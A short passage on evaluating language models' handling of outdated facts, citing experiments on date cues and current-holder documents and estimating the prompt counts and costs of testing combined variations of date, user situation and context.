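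Varying the date in the prompt is a useful test because the date can change the answer. *ViAdminShift* cites an experiment in which four open models favoured a post's older holder in 4.1% to 10.3% of the cases where they still had the newer holder's name. Adding one line with the date restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of the cases where they had favoured the older one. Documents can have a larger effect. On EvolveBench, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 55% to 27% when a question about a past office-holder came with a paragraph about the current one. Both experiments compared only answers, so they don't show whether the models' confidence also changed.

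The main practical problem is the number of combinations. With three dates, three user situations and four sets of documents, each question has 36 versions, so 500 questions would need 18,000 prompts. Running GPT-5.2 on KalshiBench cost about 10 cents a question, so testing one model might cost around $1,800, before any searches. Changing only one thing at a time would cut this to eight versions per question and about $400. But it would miss failures that appear only when changes are combined, such as when a user has moved to City B and the context still contains an up-to-date bylaw for City A.
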